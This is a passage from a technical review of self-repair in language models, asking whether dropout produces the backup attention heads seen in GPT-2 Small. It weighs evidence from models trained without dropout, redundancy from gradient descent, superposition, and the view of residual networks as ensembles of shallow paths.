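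The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 28.7 to 29.2 with a constant rate and to 29.4 with the varying one. The same models stayed at 28.7 with ordinary dropout in the attention layers. Zhou and colleagues then removed the dominant head from the trained models. The table shows how much BLEU fell on average for each of the three kinds of attention in a translation model, where the encoder reads the English and the decoder writes the German.

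| Training | Within the encoder | From decoder to encoder | Within the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DropHead | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| DropHead, constant rate | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| DropHead, varying rate | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

DropHead thus reduced the damage from removing the most important head by up to a third in the attention from decoder to encoder, where that head mattered most, and by 40% within the encoder. Zhou and colleagues designed DropHead to keep a few heads from dominating, and the simplest reading of the results is that the model came to depend less on its most important head. Doubling the number of heads per layer, without DropHead, also reduced the loss from decoder-to-encoder attention, from 1.05 to 0.92, presumably because each head did less. Later layers may also have responded to the missing head, but we can't tell from BLEU scores alone. We would need to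 measure the removed head's direct effect as well as the change in the output. The comparison also leaves out the models with ordinary attention dropout, which would have been more informative about GPT-2.

The LayerDrop results are ambiguous in the same way. Experiments with both methods show that training a network with parts missing makes it more robust to losing them, as Wang and colleagues supposed, but they don't distinguish components that share a computation from components that change their output when others are removed.

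Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues note in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* that many recent language models omit dropout, though some still use variants. They tested four models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families whose technical documentation does not mention training with dropout. They applied dropout to every layer's attention and MLP outputs while each model read one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. When the dropout was strong enough, all four models answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and the two Qwen models made no errors.

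When asked about the topic of the sentences instead, the models stayed above 95% accuracy over a range of strengths at which they could already locate the disturbance, so they were not simply drawn to the disturbed sentence. Later computation can therefore detect earlier damage even in a model trained without dropout. A backup must also make up for what is missing, and Fornasiere and colleagues did not test whether any component did this.

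## Self-repair in models trained with and without dropout

Language models can develop self-repair without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found it in a Chinchilla-type model that Google DeepMind trained with neither dropout nor the skipping of whole layers. Based on this result, they say that they "disprove" Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

It is sometimes harder to find out whether developers used dropout in other models. Meta reports a rate of 0.1 for its OPT models, on everything except the embeddings. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the same rate for GPT-2 and notes that Meta's report on LLaMA does not mention dropout. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes the Pythia models as trained without dropout. The released configuration of GPT-Neo, an early open model from EleutherAI,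 sets every dropout rate to zero. A developer may use dropout without mentioning it, so the table distinguishes "none" from "none reported".

| Model | Dropout in training | Compensation found | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-type, 7B | None | About 70% of the lost logit restored at middle layers | Resample ablation of whole attention layers, factual prompts (McGrath and colleagues) |
| Pythia, 160M to 12B | None | Partial repair of many heads on ordinary text; on the Mary and John task, full repair at 410M and about a quarter at 12B | Resample ablation of single heads (Rushing and Nanda); zero ablation of name-retrieving heads (Gupta and colleagues) |
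| GPT-Neo | None in the released configuration | Three heads change from harmful to helpful when a fourth is missing | Informal ablation of heads in one layer, repeated random tokens |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B | None reported | Repair on the Mary and John task; later components that oppose the main neuron on true/false statements | Zero ablation (Gupta and colleagues); graded doses (Ahmad and colleagues) |
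| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | None reported | Later components that oppose the main neurons on true/false statements | Graded doses (Ahmad and colleagues) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.1 | Margin between the names falls by only 11% without the three name movers | Removal of the name movers (Gong and colleagues) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 0.97 logits restored after the loss of ten heads | Zero ablation (Gupta and colleagues) |
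| OPT, 125M to 6.7B | 0.1 | Repair in the smallest and largest models | Zero ablation and rounding of weights (Gupta and colleagues) |

Every model in the table compensates to some degree, but the amounts can't be compared across rows, because removing a whole layer on factual prompts disrupts a model differently from removing a few heads on a sentence about Mary and John.

### What a counterexample can disprove

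A single model that repairs itself after training without dropout refutes the claim that self-repair requires dropout. But Wang and colleagues were trying to explain the heads in GPT-2 Small, and the same behaviour can have different causes in different models. Dropout could still be responsible for some of the repair in GPT-2 Small, or could increase repair that would have developed anyway. McGrath and colleagues could not test either possibility because they had no copy of their model trained with dropout.

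The 70% recovery also includes the effect of MLP layers cancelling less after the ablation. Dropout should discourage such cancellation, so finding it in a model trained without dropout is weak evidence against the dropout hypothesis. The increased effect of later attention layers is better evidence because it looks more like what backup heads do.

In Pythia-1B, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.80 logits to the margin between the two names, and the margin rose by 0.23 logits instead of falling. The combined contribution of the other attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, increased by 1.11 logits. On the prompts used to select responders, one head accounted for at least 90% of the positive changes.

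Gupta and colleagues then repeated the ablation with that head's output fixed at its value in the intact model. The margin fell by only 0.10 logits, presumably because other components compensated in turn. When they also fixed the copy-suppression heads, the margin fell by 0.82 logits, about as much as expected without repair. A model trained without dropout can therefore compensate fully for the loss of important heads, which preserves its answer.

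This result still does not establish that dropout-free models have idle backups like those in GPT-2 Small. A head's contribution can rise by 1 logit because the head starts promoting "Mary" or because it stops suppressing it, and the totals for Pythia-1B do not separate these cases. The same is true of a whole attention layer in the Chinchilla-type model, since it may contain heads of both kinds. There is therefore strong evidence that self-repair in general can arise without dropout, but weaker evidence that idle backups can.

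Applying dropout to finished models also shows why behaviour is a poor guide to training history. The four models that could locate a sentence disturbed by dropout were trained without dropout or added noise, according to their documentation. In a further test on more models, Fornasiere and colleagues showed each model one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed its activations. With no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. Most answered "yes" at least 66% of the time at the strongest dropout tested, and at least 95.9% of the time at the strongest random noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well than the others.

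Qwen3-32B could distinguish the two disturbances to some extent even without examples. It strongly tended to answer "dropout", but had almost no initial preference between "masking" and "jitter". With those two labels, it correctly identified noise in up to 89.6% of cases, Fornasiere and colleagues report. The other models did not show this pattern. Since the models reacted to noise as well as to missing activations, they are probably sensitive to unusual activations in general, and this sensitivity need not come from training with dropout. Similarly, GPT-2 Small's ability to cope well with a missing head does not show that it learned to do so from dropout.

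### Comparing model families

One could try to estimate the effect of dropout by testing whether models trained with it compensate more. McDougall and colleagues studied copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat. They found it in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, though it was weaker than in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for copy-suppression heads, one of the known sources of self-repair.

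The difference in strength is hard to attribute to dropout because the Pythia models also lack tied embeddings. In GPT-2, the embeddings are tied, meaning the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the start and the final vector into logits at the end. If e is the vector for "love", having e in the residual stream adds e · e to the logit of "love", before any rescaling. This is the squared length of e, which is always positive, so the model initially tends to repeat the current word. McDougall and colleagues speculate that suppression heads might form to counter that tendency. The strongest ones they found were in GPT-2 Small and a set of GPT models from Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings. But tying cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia also has suppression heads.

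Gupta and colleagues measured how much copy suppression lowers the margin between the names before any ablation. It reduced the margin by about 25% in Pythia-410M, 9% in GPT-2 XL and 5% in Pythia-12B. Which family has stronger copy suppression therefore depends on which sizes one compares, and perhaps also on how one identifies the heads.

A forum comment describes an informal test of GPT-Neo. The investigator gave the model ten random tokens, then the same ten again. During the repeat, four heads in layer 6 attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, which is the token the model needs to predict next. Ablating head 6.1 increased the loss, as one would expect, but ablating heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 reduced it. After 6.1 had been ablated, however, ablating the other three increased the loss.

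These heads are all in the same layer, so removing one cannot change what the others write. Either later layers used the same outputs differently, as the investigator guessed, or the outputs became more valuable once there was less other support for the right token. The investigator had the impression that models trained without dropout compensate less, but the comment includes no matching measurement from a model trained with dropout, and it covers only a few heads in one layer on an artificial task.

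Model size can also outweigh any effect of dropout. To see how compression affects a model, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of name-retrieving heads to 4-bit precision, which damages the heads without removing them. They then calculated how much of the lost direct contribution reached the output. The rest of the network compensated for 45% of the loss in Pythia-410M and 9% in Pythia-12B. In the OPT family, which was trained with dropout, it compensated for 59% at 125M parameters and 2% at 6.7B.

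Dropout seems to increase repair when only the smallest models are compared and to reduce it when only the largest are, but the models differ in size in both comparisons. The low figure for OPT-6.7B also depends on the kind of damage, since the same model showed substantial repair when Gupta and colleagues removed heads entirely. Any effect of dropout would have to be large to be noticeable despite differences like these.

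### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

A newer comparison points in the opposite direction from the dropout hypothesis. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether each layer adds to or reverses what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), many neighbouring layers opposed each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

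GPT-2 and Phi were exceptions in showing no correction between layers, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the architecture may explain this. Phi-3 is based on Llama 2 but, like GPT-2, has dropout blocks after its attention and MLP layers. If dropout simply taught models to compensate, GPT-2 and Phi should have shown the most correction.

Dropout may affect different kinds of compensation differently, which would help explain the contrast. It should discourage a layer from erasing part of its neighbour's output, even if it encourages backups. GPT-2 Small partly fits this account because it has backup heads and its neighbouring layers do not generally oppose each other. However, most of the heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in it already opposed the upstream signal in the intact model, which does not fit the account.

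It is unclear whether dropout contributes to the contrast. The evidence that Microsoft used it to train Phi is weak. The code includes dropout blocks, but that does not show they were active, because a block does nothing when its rate is zero. The released configuration of Phi-3 Mini sets all its dropout rates to zero, although that file may not record the original training settings.

GPT-2 differs from the five other families in much more than dropout. It is older and smaller, encodes word positions differently, uses another form of normalization, and trained on far less text. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent opposition after 5% of training and the beginnings of it after 21%, or about half a trillion tokens. OpenAI's training collection for GPT-2 was 40 gigabytes, or roughly ten billion tokens, so even ten passes through it would be only a fifth of that. GPT-2 may have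 stopped training too early for opposition to develop. Short training cannot explain Phi-3, which trained on trillions of tokens, but Microsoft relied on heavily filtered and synthetic text, which also distinguishes Phi-3 from the five families.

### Models that differ only in dropout

Isolating the effect of dropout requires models that are otherwise identical. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* describes a suitable set: BERT-base, which fills in masked words, and the 160-million and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, trained at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The experiments also included early dropout, which was turned off after the first 35% of training. In single-epoch training, a model sees each text only once and has little opportunity to overfit, so much of the usual reason for dropout disappears.

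They compared the models' loss and their performance on three kinds of task: telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (BLiMP), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The models trained without dropout did best on every measure. This helps explain why many developers have abandoned dropout, and it means that any robustness dropout provides comes with worse performance.

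The researchers also tested how easily they could edit a masked-word model after training, using one method that changes weights and another that changes internal representations. Models trained without dropout were easier to edit. Dropout may make editing harder by spreading information over more components, so that a local change reaches less of it, or by leading later components to counteract the change. The success of an edit cannot distinguish the first explanation, redundancy, from the second, self-repair, because it does not show how each component responded.

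No published study appears to have measured self-repair on these models, or on any other set that differs only in dropout. The researchers released their trained models, so much of the work would consist of running existing tests on them. An experiment that could settle the question would proceed as follows:

1. In each Pythia model, rank the attention heads by their direct effect on the correct token, using text that none of the models saw in training.
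2. Ablate heads in that order until every model has lost the same direct effect, for example 0.5 logits. If models trained with dropout need more ablations to reach that point, dropout has spread the work across more heads.
3. Calculate self-repair and divide it into support that grew, opposition that shrank, and the effect of the final normalization.
4. Repeat the ablation while holding the responding components at their intact outputs, to check that their response protects the prediction.
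5. Do the same for several training runs at each dropout rate, because two runs at the same rate may also differ.

The division in step 3 matters because dropout could change the sources of repair without changing the total. Suppose that, after a loss of 0.5 logits, the model trained without dropout recovers 0.2 through reduced opposition and 0.1 through backups. The model trained with dropout might instead recover 0.1 through reduced opposition and 0.2 through backups. Both would recover 0.3 logits, so someone who compared only the totals would conclude that dropout had no effect.

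Researchers would also have to allow for differences in capability, because a model that predicts text less well may have weaker heads and less to repair, whatever its dropout rate. They could compare the models at points in training where their losses are equal, as well as at the end. If the result were positive, they would still need to find out which form of dropout was responsible. They could train one set of models with dropout only on the attention weights and another with dropout only on the layer outputs, since only the first form regularly deprives a single head of the token it needs.

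Models trained with early dropout could show whether backups last after dropout ends. Weight decay should then gradually shrink any backup that is idle in the intact model. If backups formed early and faded over the remaining 65% of training, that would be good evidence that dropout had built them. If they persisted at full strength, they would probably be doing something useful on ordinary text.

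## Redundancy that gradient descent produces without dropout

Training without dropout doesn't deliberately remove components, but it may still produce components that duplicate each other's work. Gradient descent tends to divide a task among components that carry the same information. It may also accidentally break components, making spares useful, or pack so many features into the residual stream that components have to correct for one another. Any of these could help a model survive an ablation, but self-repair also requires later components to change their output in response.

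### How duplicates come to share the work

Gradient descent can split weight evenly between two copies of a feature even without dropout, whose penalty favours such a split. If both copies equal 1 and the target is 1, any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. When both weights start at zero, they receive the same gradient at every step and rise together until each reaches 0.5.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains the general result for linear models. Each training example moves the weights along its own feature vector, so training can only move them in directions that the data span. Gradient descent therefore reaches the weights closest to its starting point among all those that fit the data. If it starts at zero, these are the weights with the smallest norm, and so the smallest sum of squares. The sum is 0.5²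 + 0.5² = 0.5 for the even split and 1 if a single feature has all the weight. As long as training converges to a perfect fit, the result does not depend on the step size, the batch size or, from a zero start, the use of common forms of momentum.

Gradient descent alone preserves any initial difference between the two weights. For example, weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. Weight decay gradually removes this difference because it pulls both weights toward zero while fitting the data keeps their sum near 1. In a linear model, weight decay and starting at zero both favour sharing the sum evenly between the weights.

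The split is less even when one duplicate is stronger. If the features equal 1 and 2, gradient descent from zero gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.4, so the features contribute 0.2 and 0.8 to the answer. Most language model developers instead use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. In this example, Adam would raise both weights at the same rate until each reached one third, so the contributions would be one third and two thirds.

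### What changes in deep networks

In a deep network, a component's contribution depends on a product of weights. For example, an attention head passes information through two learned matrices in a row. The simplest model of this gives each feature a coefficient y², where y is the weight that training adjusts. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, small starting weights in this model lead to the solution with the smallest sum of coefficients, not the smallest sum of their squares. For identical duplicates, the coefficients sum to 1 however the contribution is divided among them, so minimizing the sum does not favor an even split.

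The starting weights determine the split instead. Each weight now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so the ratio between the two persists. If they start at 0.02 and 0.01, their squares have a ratio of 4 to 1, and the duplicates end up contributing 0.8 and 0.2 of the output. In the linear model, the same starting weights would have led to 0.505 and 0.495. A difference in feature strength matters even more. If both weights start at 0.01 but one feature is twice as strong, that feature ends up contributing more than 99% of the output, compared with 80% in the linear model when the weights start at zero. Weight decay no longer evens out the split between identical duplicates, because the squared weights sum to 1 for every split.

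Depth does not always prevent sharing. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) proves that fully connected linear networks are still biased toward the smallest-norm predictor as their starting weights shrink toward zero. In some other linear networks, the outcome also depends on the relative size of the starting weights in adjacent layers.

Transformers are more complicated than any of these models, but heads that work in parallel through products of weights most resemble the squared case, so we would expect a few strong heads and several weak ones doing the same job. Gong and colleagues found roughly this pattern in GPT-2 Small. In the intact model, the three name movers contributed 2.52 logits to the margin between "Mary" and "John", or 0.84 per head, while the eight backups contributed 0.57 in total, or 0.07 per head. But OpenAI probably used dropout for GPT-2, which may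 have contributed to the pattern.

### How much redundancy trained models contain

Researchers noticed redundant attention heads before they described self-repair. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found that they could remove a large share of the heads from trained transformers without much loss in performance, and could reduce some layers to a single head. Their models included BERT, whose standard training recipe uses dropout. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. A small drop in performance after an ablation could mean that the component did little, that copies of it remained, or that later components responded.

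Gong and colleagues separated some of these possibilities by removing heads both individually and together. They measured how much each removal lowered the margin between the names, which was 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 Small | Sum of the drops when removed singly | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
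| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group can compensate for the loss of the other, so serious damage appears only when both are removed. For random sets of the same size, the drop from removing both was close to the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

The documented backup heads account for about half of the compensation among heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' contribution grew by 1.11 logits, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. At least some of that second increase came from heads that pushed against "Mary" less strongly than before.

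To measure the part that any one head plays, Gong and colleagues define repair by a candidate head u after the removal of a set of heads S:

repair(u | S) = m(S ablated) − m(S ablated, u frozen)

Here m is performance on the task, and freezing u means fixing its output at the value it had in the intact model. If the margin is 2.29 after the ablation and 2.19 when the experimenters also freeze u, the repair by u is 0.10. A redundant head whose output never changes has zero repair, however useful it is.

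They compared this quantity with the growth in each head's importance, measured by how much more ablating the head disturbs the model's predictions once S is gone. They removed four kinds of head from the circuit for the Mary and John task and ranked the remaining heads by both measures. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Heads removed | What they do | Rank correlation between growth and repair |
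|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | Attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token | 0.030 |

The correlation between the two rankings was positive in 11 of 12 tests, three for each kind of head, and averaged 0.123. It measures how closely the rankings agree, not the amount of repair. It is so weak that a head's growing importance is a poor predictor of whether its change in output repairs the damage.

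A head can become more important while its output stays the same. Suppose two S-inhibition heads each raise a name mover's attention score for "Mary" by 2 relative to its score for "John". With both present, the name mover gives "Mary" 98% of the attention it divides between the names. Without one of them it gives "Mary" 88%, and without either, 50%. Removing the second head does nearly four times as much damage as removing the first, even though the second head's output didn't change when the first was removed. Researchers who measure only importance can therefore mistake plain redundancy for a backup.

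Gong and colleagues also tested models trained without dropout. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and the ten other heads whose importance grew most, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated random tokens. The total damage was 1.9 times as great as with ten random heads in Pythia-160M, 6.6 times in Pythia-410M, 5.0 times in Pythia-1.4B and 4.6 times in GPT-Neo 1.3B.

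In three of these four models, however, choosing the ten heads by their importance in the intact model worked about as well or better. For GPT-Neo, this choice gave a ratio of 8.8 instead of 4.6. Many of the heads that matter after the main induction heads are lost already matter before, as expected of duplicates that share the work. These tests are therefore clearer evidence of redundancy without dropout than of idle backups.

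### Why sharing does not make later components grow

When one copy of a component is ablated, the remaining copies limit the damage just by producing the same output as before. Redundancy alone therefore does not explain why the backup heads in GPT-2 Small contribute more after the name mover heads are ablated.

One might hope that gradient descent would produce growth once the duplicates sit in different layers, where the later one can read the earlier one's output. The simplest case gives the opposite result. Let an earlier component write x = a · u, and let a later one read both x and u:

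y = x + p · u + q · x

With u = 1, a target of 1 and all three weights starting at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends near a = 0.48, p = 0.47 and q = 0.11. The weight q becomes positive because increasing it brings the output closer to the target while the output is still too small. In the intact model, each component supplies about half of the output, with the later one contributing 0.47 + 0.11 × 0.48 = 0.52. Removing x reduces the later component's contribution to 0.47.

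Most of the later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested work against the upstream signal and contribute more as it weakens. The backups in GPT-2 Small also respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' output rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

Opposition of this kind needs its own explanation, since sharing does not produce it in the toy model. Ahmad and colleagues also found that a later component's response tended to be larger when its reading weights aligned more closely with the direction in which the upstream neuron writes (rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models). Alignment predicted the later components' effects in the intact model about equally well, so this relationship is not specific to compensation, but it suggests that the coupling lies in learned weights. The models' base versions showed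 the same response before instruction tuning, so it probably arose in pretraining.

### Accidental breakage during training

Training might reward a real response to damage if gradient descent occasionally broke components, the "natural dropout" that McGrath and colleagues conjecture but do not test. The toy model of a backup, in which the later component adds b · (u − x), shows what the conjecture requires. Suppose that for a fraction q of training steps, x loses a share s of its value. If the right output is u, then

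expected loss = q · s² · (1 − b)² · u²

At b = 0 the slope is −2qs²u², so the pressure to build a backup is proportional to the share of training the component spends broken and to the square of the fraction of its output it loses. If it fails completely once every 1,000 steps and recovers after one step, the slope is −0.002u², about a hundredth of the slope with dropout at a rate of 0.1. If each failure lasts 100 steps, the slope is −0.2u², nearly the same as with dropout. For the same share of training spent broken, losing a tenth of the output creates a hundredth of the pressure that complete failure does.

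The broken component also receives gradients, and if it recovers within a few steps, later components have little time to learn a response. If it never recovers, another component replaces it instead of becoming a backup. The failures must also recur often enough to outweigh weight decay. With a small penalty of 0.005b² and u = 1, the backup settles at a strength of 0.95 when the component is completely broken a tenth of the time, but at 0.17 when it is broken a thousandth of the time.

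Gradient noise may break components during training, because each step uses a small sample of text and can move weights in a direction that is wrong for other text. *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) tracked how much the gradient's direction varied while small language models trained. It varied less without dropout than with it, especially early on, which doesn't support gradient noise as an explanation for self-repair in dropout-free models. However, noisy gradients don't necessarily break components, and the measurement does not show whether any component stopped working.

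Loss spikes, in which the training loss suddenly jumps and then usually falls again, are unlikely to train backups. A backup can learn only if the same component fails repeatedly while the components that could replace it still work, whereas a spike shows that the whole model became worse. Even if spikes took up 2% of training and each disabled one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads at random, any given head would be missing for only about 0.014% of training. By comparison, attention dropout at 0.1 cuts a name mover off from "Mary" 10% of the time. Developers sometimes respond to a severe spike by returning to an earlier copy of the model, which also discards anything the network learned during the spike.

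A preference for flat minima could favour backups even if no component ever fails outright. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and many researchers think that noisy training favours such regions. In the toy model, let x = a · u with a = 1. If a shifts by a small amount δ, the output changes by (1 − b) · δ · u, so a stronger backup makes the minimum flatter. This is natural dropout on a very small scale. If a varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope on b is −0.0002u², about a thousandth of the slope from dropout at 0.1. A network can also reach a flatter minimum without creating a backup, and one that tolerates tiny changes in a weight may not withstand the loss of a whole head.

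Natural dropout is therefore possible, but these indirect signs give it little support. Researchers could test it directly by saving a model at closely spaced training steps and looking for heads whose direct effect collapses and then returns. If the conjecture is right, compensation for those heads should grow while they are broken, and heads that break more often should end up with stronger backups.

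### Superposition and interference

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as an alternative explanation that others suggested to them. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so writing one feature also slightly activates others. This unwanted activation is called interference.

Interference could lead to compensation if later components learned to cancel it. Suppose the directions of two features have a dot product of 0.3, and the second feature raises the logit of "baseball". A component that writes the first feature at strength 1 then adds 0.3 to that logit by accident. On most texts this is an error, so training should favour a later component that reads the first feature and subtracts 0.3. If an experimenter ablates the earlier component on a text where "baseball" happens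 to be correct, the accidental support and the correction both disappear. The logit stays the same although the direct effect has fallen by 0.3, which is self-repair of 0.3 by the formula. This would be standing compensation, selected during training because it made predictions more accurate rather than because it protected against damage.

Cancelled interference does not explain why a backup head copies "Mary" more strongly when the name movers are missing. Superposition also makes spare copies harder to explain, because a network with too few dimensions for its features would reduce its loss more by using its capacity for something new. Late MLP layers in the Chinchilla-type model did cancel earlier contributions, but they lowered the logit of the token that the model ranked highest. If they were correcting interference, they would more likely cancel stray support for unrelated tokens.

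The LessWrong post *superposition and dropout* describes a small experiment comparing toy models trained with and without dropout. Dropout generally reduced superposition, with an exception involving features of unequal importance. One commenter guessed that dropout reduces superposition within each component but increases redundancy between components. If so, a model trained without dropout should contain more interference to cancel and fewer spare copies.

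The experiment did not measure how later components responded to an ablation, and McGrath and colleagues did not test superposition. Researchers could test whether interference causes compensation by training small networks with the same features but different numbers of dimensions, then removing one component at a time. If it does, compensation should weaken as the number of dimensions approaches the number of features, and it should be strongest between components whose features overlap most.

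## Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths

A network may also survive losing a layer because of how its layers connect. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running sum, so information can bypass any block. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) argued that such a network works more like a large collection of shallow networks than like one deep network. On this account, deleting a block does little harm because many of the shallow networks never used it. They studied image classifiers, but language models have the same residual design.

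### Counting the paths

Take an input y₀ and three blocks, f₁, f₂ and f₃:

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

The structure is easiest to see if each block simply multiplies its input by a number, a, b or c. Then

y₃ = (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) · y₀ = (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc) · y₀

Each of the eight terms is a path from input to output that goes through some blocks and skips the rest. The term ac goes through the first and third blocks, and the term 1 skips all three. Deleting the second block sets b to zero, which removes the four terms containing b and leaves 1, a, c and ac. Every additional block doubles the number of paths, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Deleting any one block leaves half of them. Veit and colleagues call this expansion the unraveled view.

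A chain of three layers without skip connections computes only abc · y₀. Deleting the second layer breaks this single path, because the third layer then receives the first layer's output, a kind of input it never received during training.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks in image networks

To test this difference, Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block residual network and a plain 15-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They skipped no blocks during training, and afterwards deleted one block or layer at a time. Deleting any layer of the plain network raised its error to around 90%, the same as guessing. Deleting a block from the residual network had little effect unless it was one of the few that also reduce the image's resolution, and those deletions raised the error only modestly. A larger residual network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

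Deleting more blocks raised the error gradually, from 6.1% for the full network to about 20% with ten of the 54 blocks gone. With 20 gone, performance collapsed. Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which creates paths the network never used in training, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. They could swap only blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same dimensions. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that this kept every block within its own stage of the network, so the experiment never swapped very early blocks with very late ones.

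Deleting ten blocks leaves only one path in 1,024, but the deleted paths are mostly long ones, which helps explain the network's remaining accuracy. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. To find out which lengths matter for training, Veit and colleagues ran images through the whole network and then sent the gradient back along one randomly chosen path at a time, taking 1,000 measurements for each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. After adjusting for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

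The fraction of paths of length x that survive the deletion of d blocks out of n is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For the 54-block network this gives:

| Path length | Paths left after 1 deletion | Paths left after 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 91% | 34% |
| 17 blocks | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 blocks | 50% | 0.04% |

A path can carry a lot of gradient without contributing much to the answer, so Veit and colleagues also retrained the network using 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images. The typical path was then only 11 or 12 blocks long. The retrained network had an error of 5.96%, statistically indistinguishable from the original 6.1%, so the network did not need its long paths to learn the task.

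A residual network seems to tolerate losing one block without special training, but to need training with missing blocks to tolerate losing many. Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training, and it was only slightly more robust than the ordinary network. Training with missing layers greatly helped the language models that Fan and colleagues shortened, but those models lost half their layers at once.

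### How far the word "ensemble" applies

An ensemble usually combines separately trained models by averaging their predictions. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are not strict ensembles. They argue that the networks behave like ensembles, mainly because performance declines smoothly as blocks are removed. This is fairly weak evidence, because any system in which many parts each contribute a little will also decline smoothly as parts are removed.

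The paths differ from the members of an ordinary ensemble in that they share weights. If someone discards one of eight separately trained networks, seven remain, whereas deleting one of three blocks destroys four paths out of eight. Sharing also means that paths make the same mistakes, since an error in one block affects every path that goes through it. This limits the benefit of averaging. If n predictions each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

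σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging a thousand predictions reduces the variance to a thousandth of a single prediction's variance if ρ = 0, but if ρ = 0.5, it can't fall below half, however many predictions are averaged.

Gradient descent also trains all the paths together. The loss does not require any single path to give a sensible answer alone, and blocks can come to depend on each other, as Srivastava and colleagues described for co-adapted units. The deletion experiments show that the network does not depend heavily on most individual blocks, but they do not measure how well any one path would classify images, because the damaged networks still combined a huge number of paths.

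Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, object to the path count. Splitting the output into 2ⁿ terms requires f₂(p + q) to equal f₂(p) + f₂(q), which is true of multiplication by a number but not of real blocks. Suppose a block outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. Given 0.8 from the original input and 0.8 from the first block, it outputs 0.6. Given either alone, it outputs zero, so its output does not split into one part for each path. Wu and colleagues therefore count one sub-network for the input and one for each block, or 55 for a network of 54 blocks, the last of which still contains all the earlier blocks.

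They do accept that gradients travel mostly along short paths, and concluded from this that very deep residual networks waste some of their depth. They built a wider network with 17 blocks that outperformed a 200-layer one on ImageNet. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, extended the ensemble idea by putting several residual functions in parallel in each block. With the same number of parameters, their 14-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against 6.61% and 6.37% for two 110-layer versions. An 8-layer network did worse, at 7.37%, so width can replace much of the depth but not all of it.

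Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that the ensemble changes as the network learns, with shallow sub-networks dominating at first and deeper ones gaining influence later. If so, the paths that matter in a finished network may be longer than those that mattered early in training.

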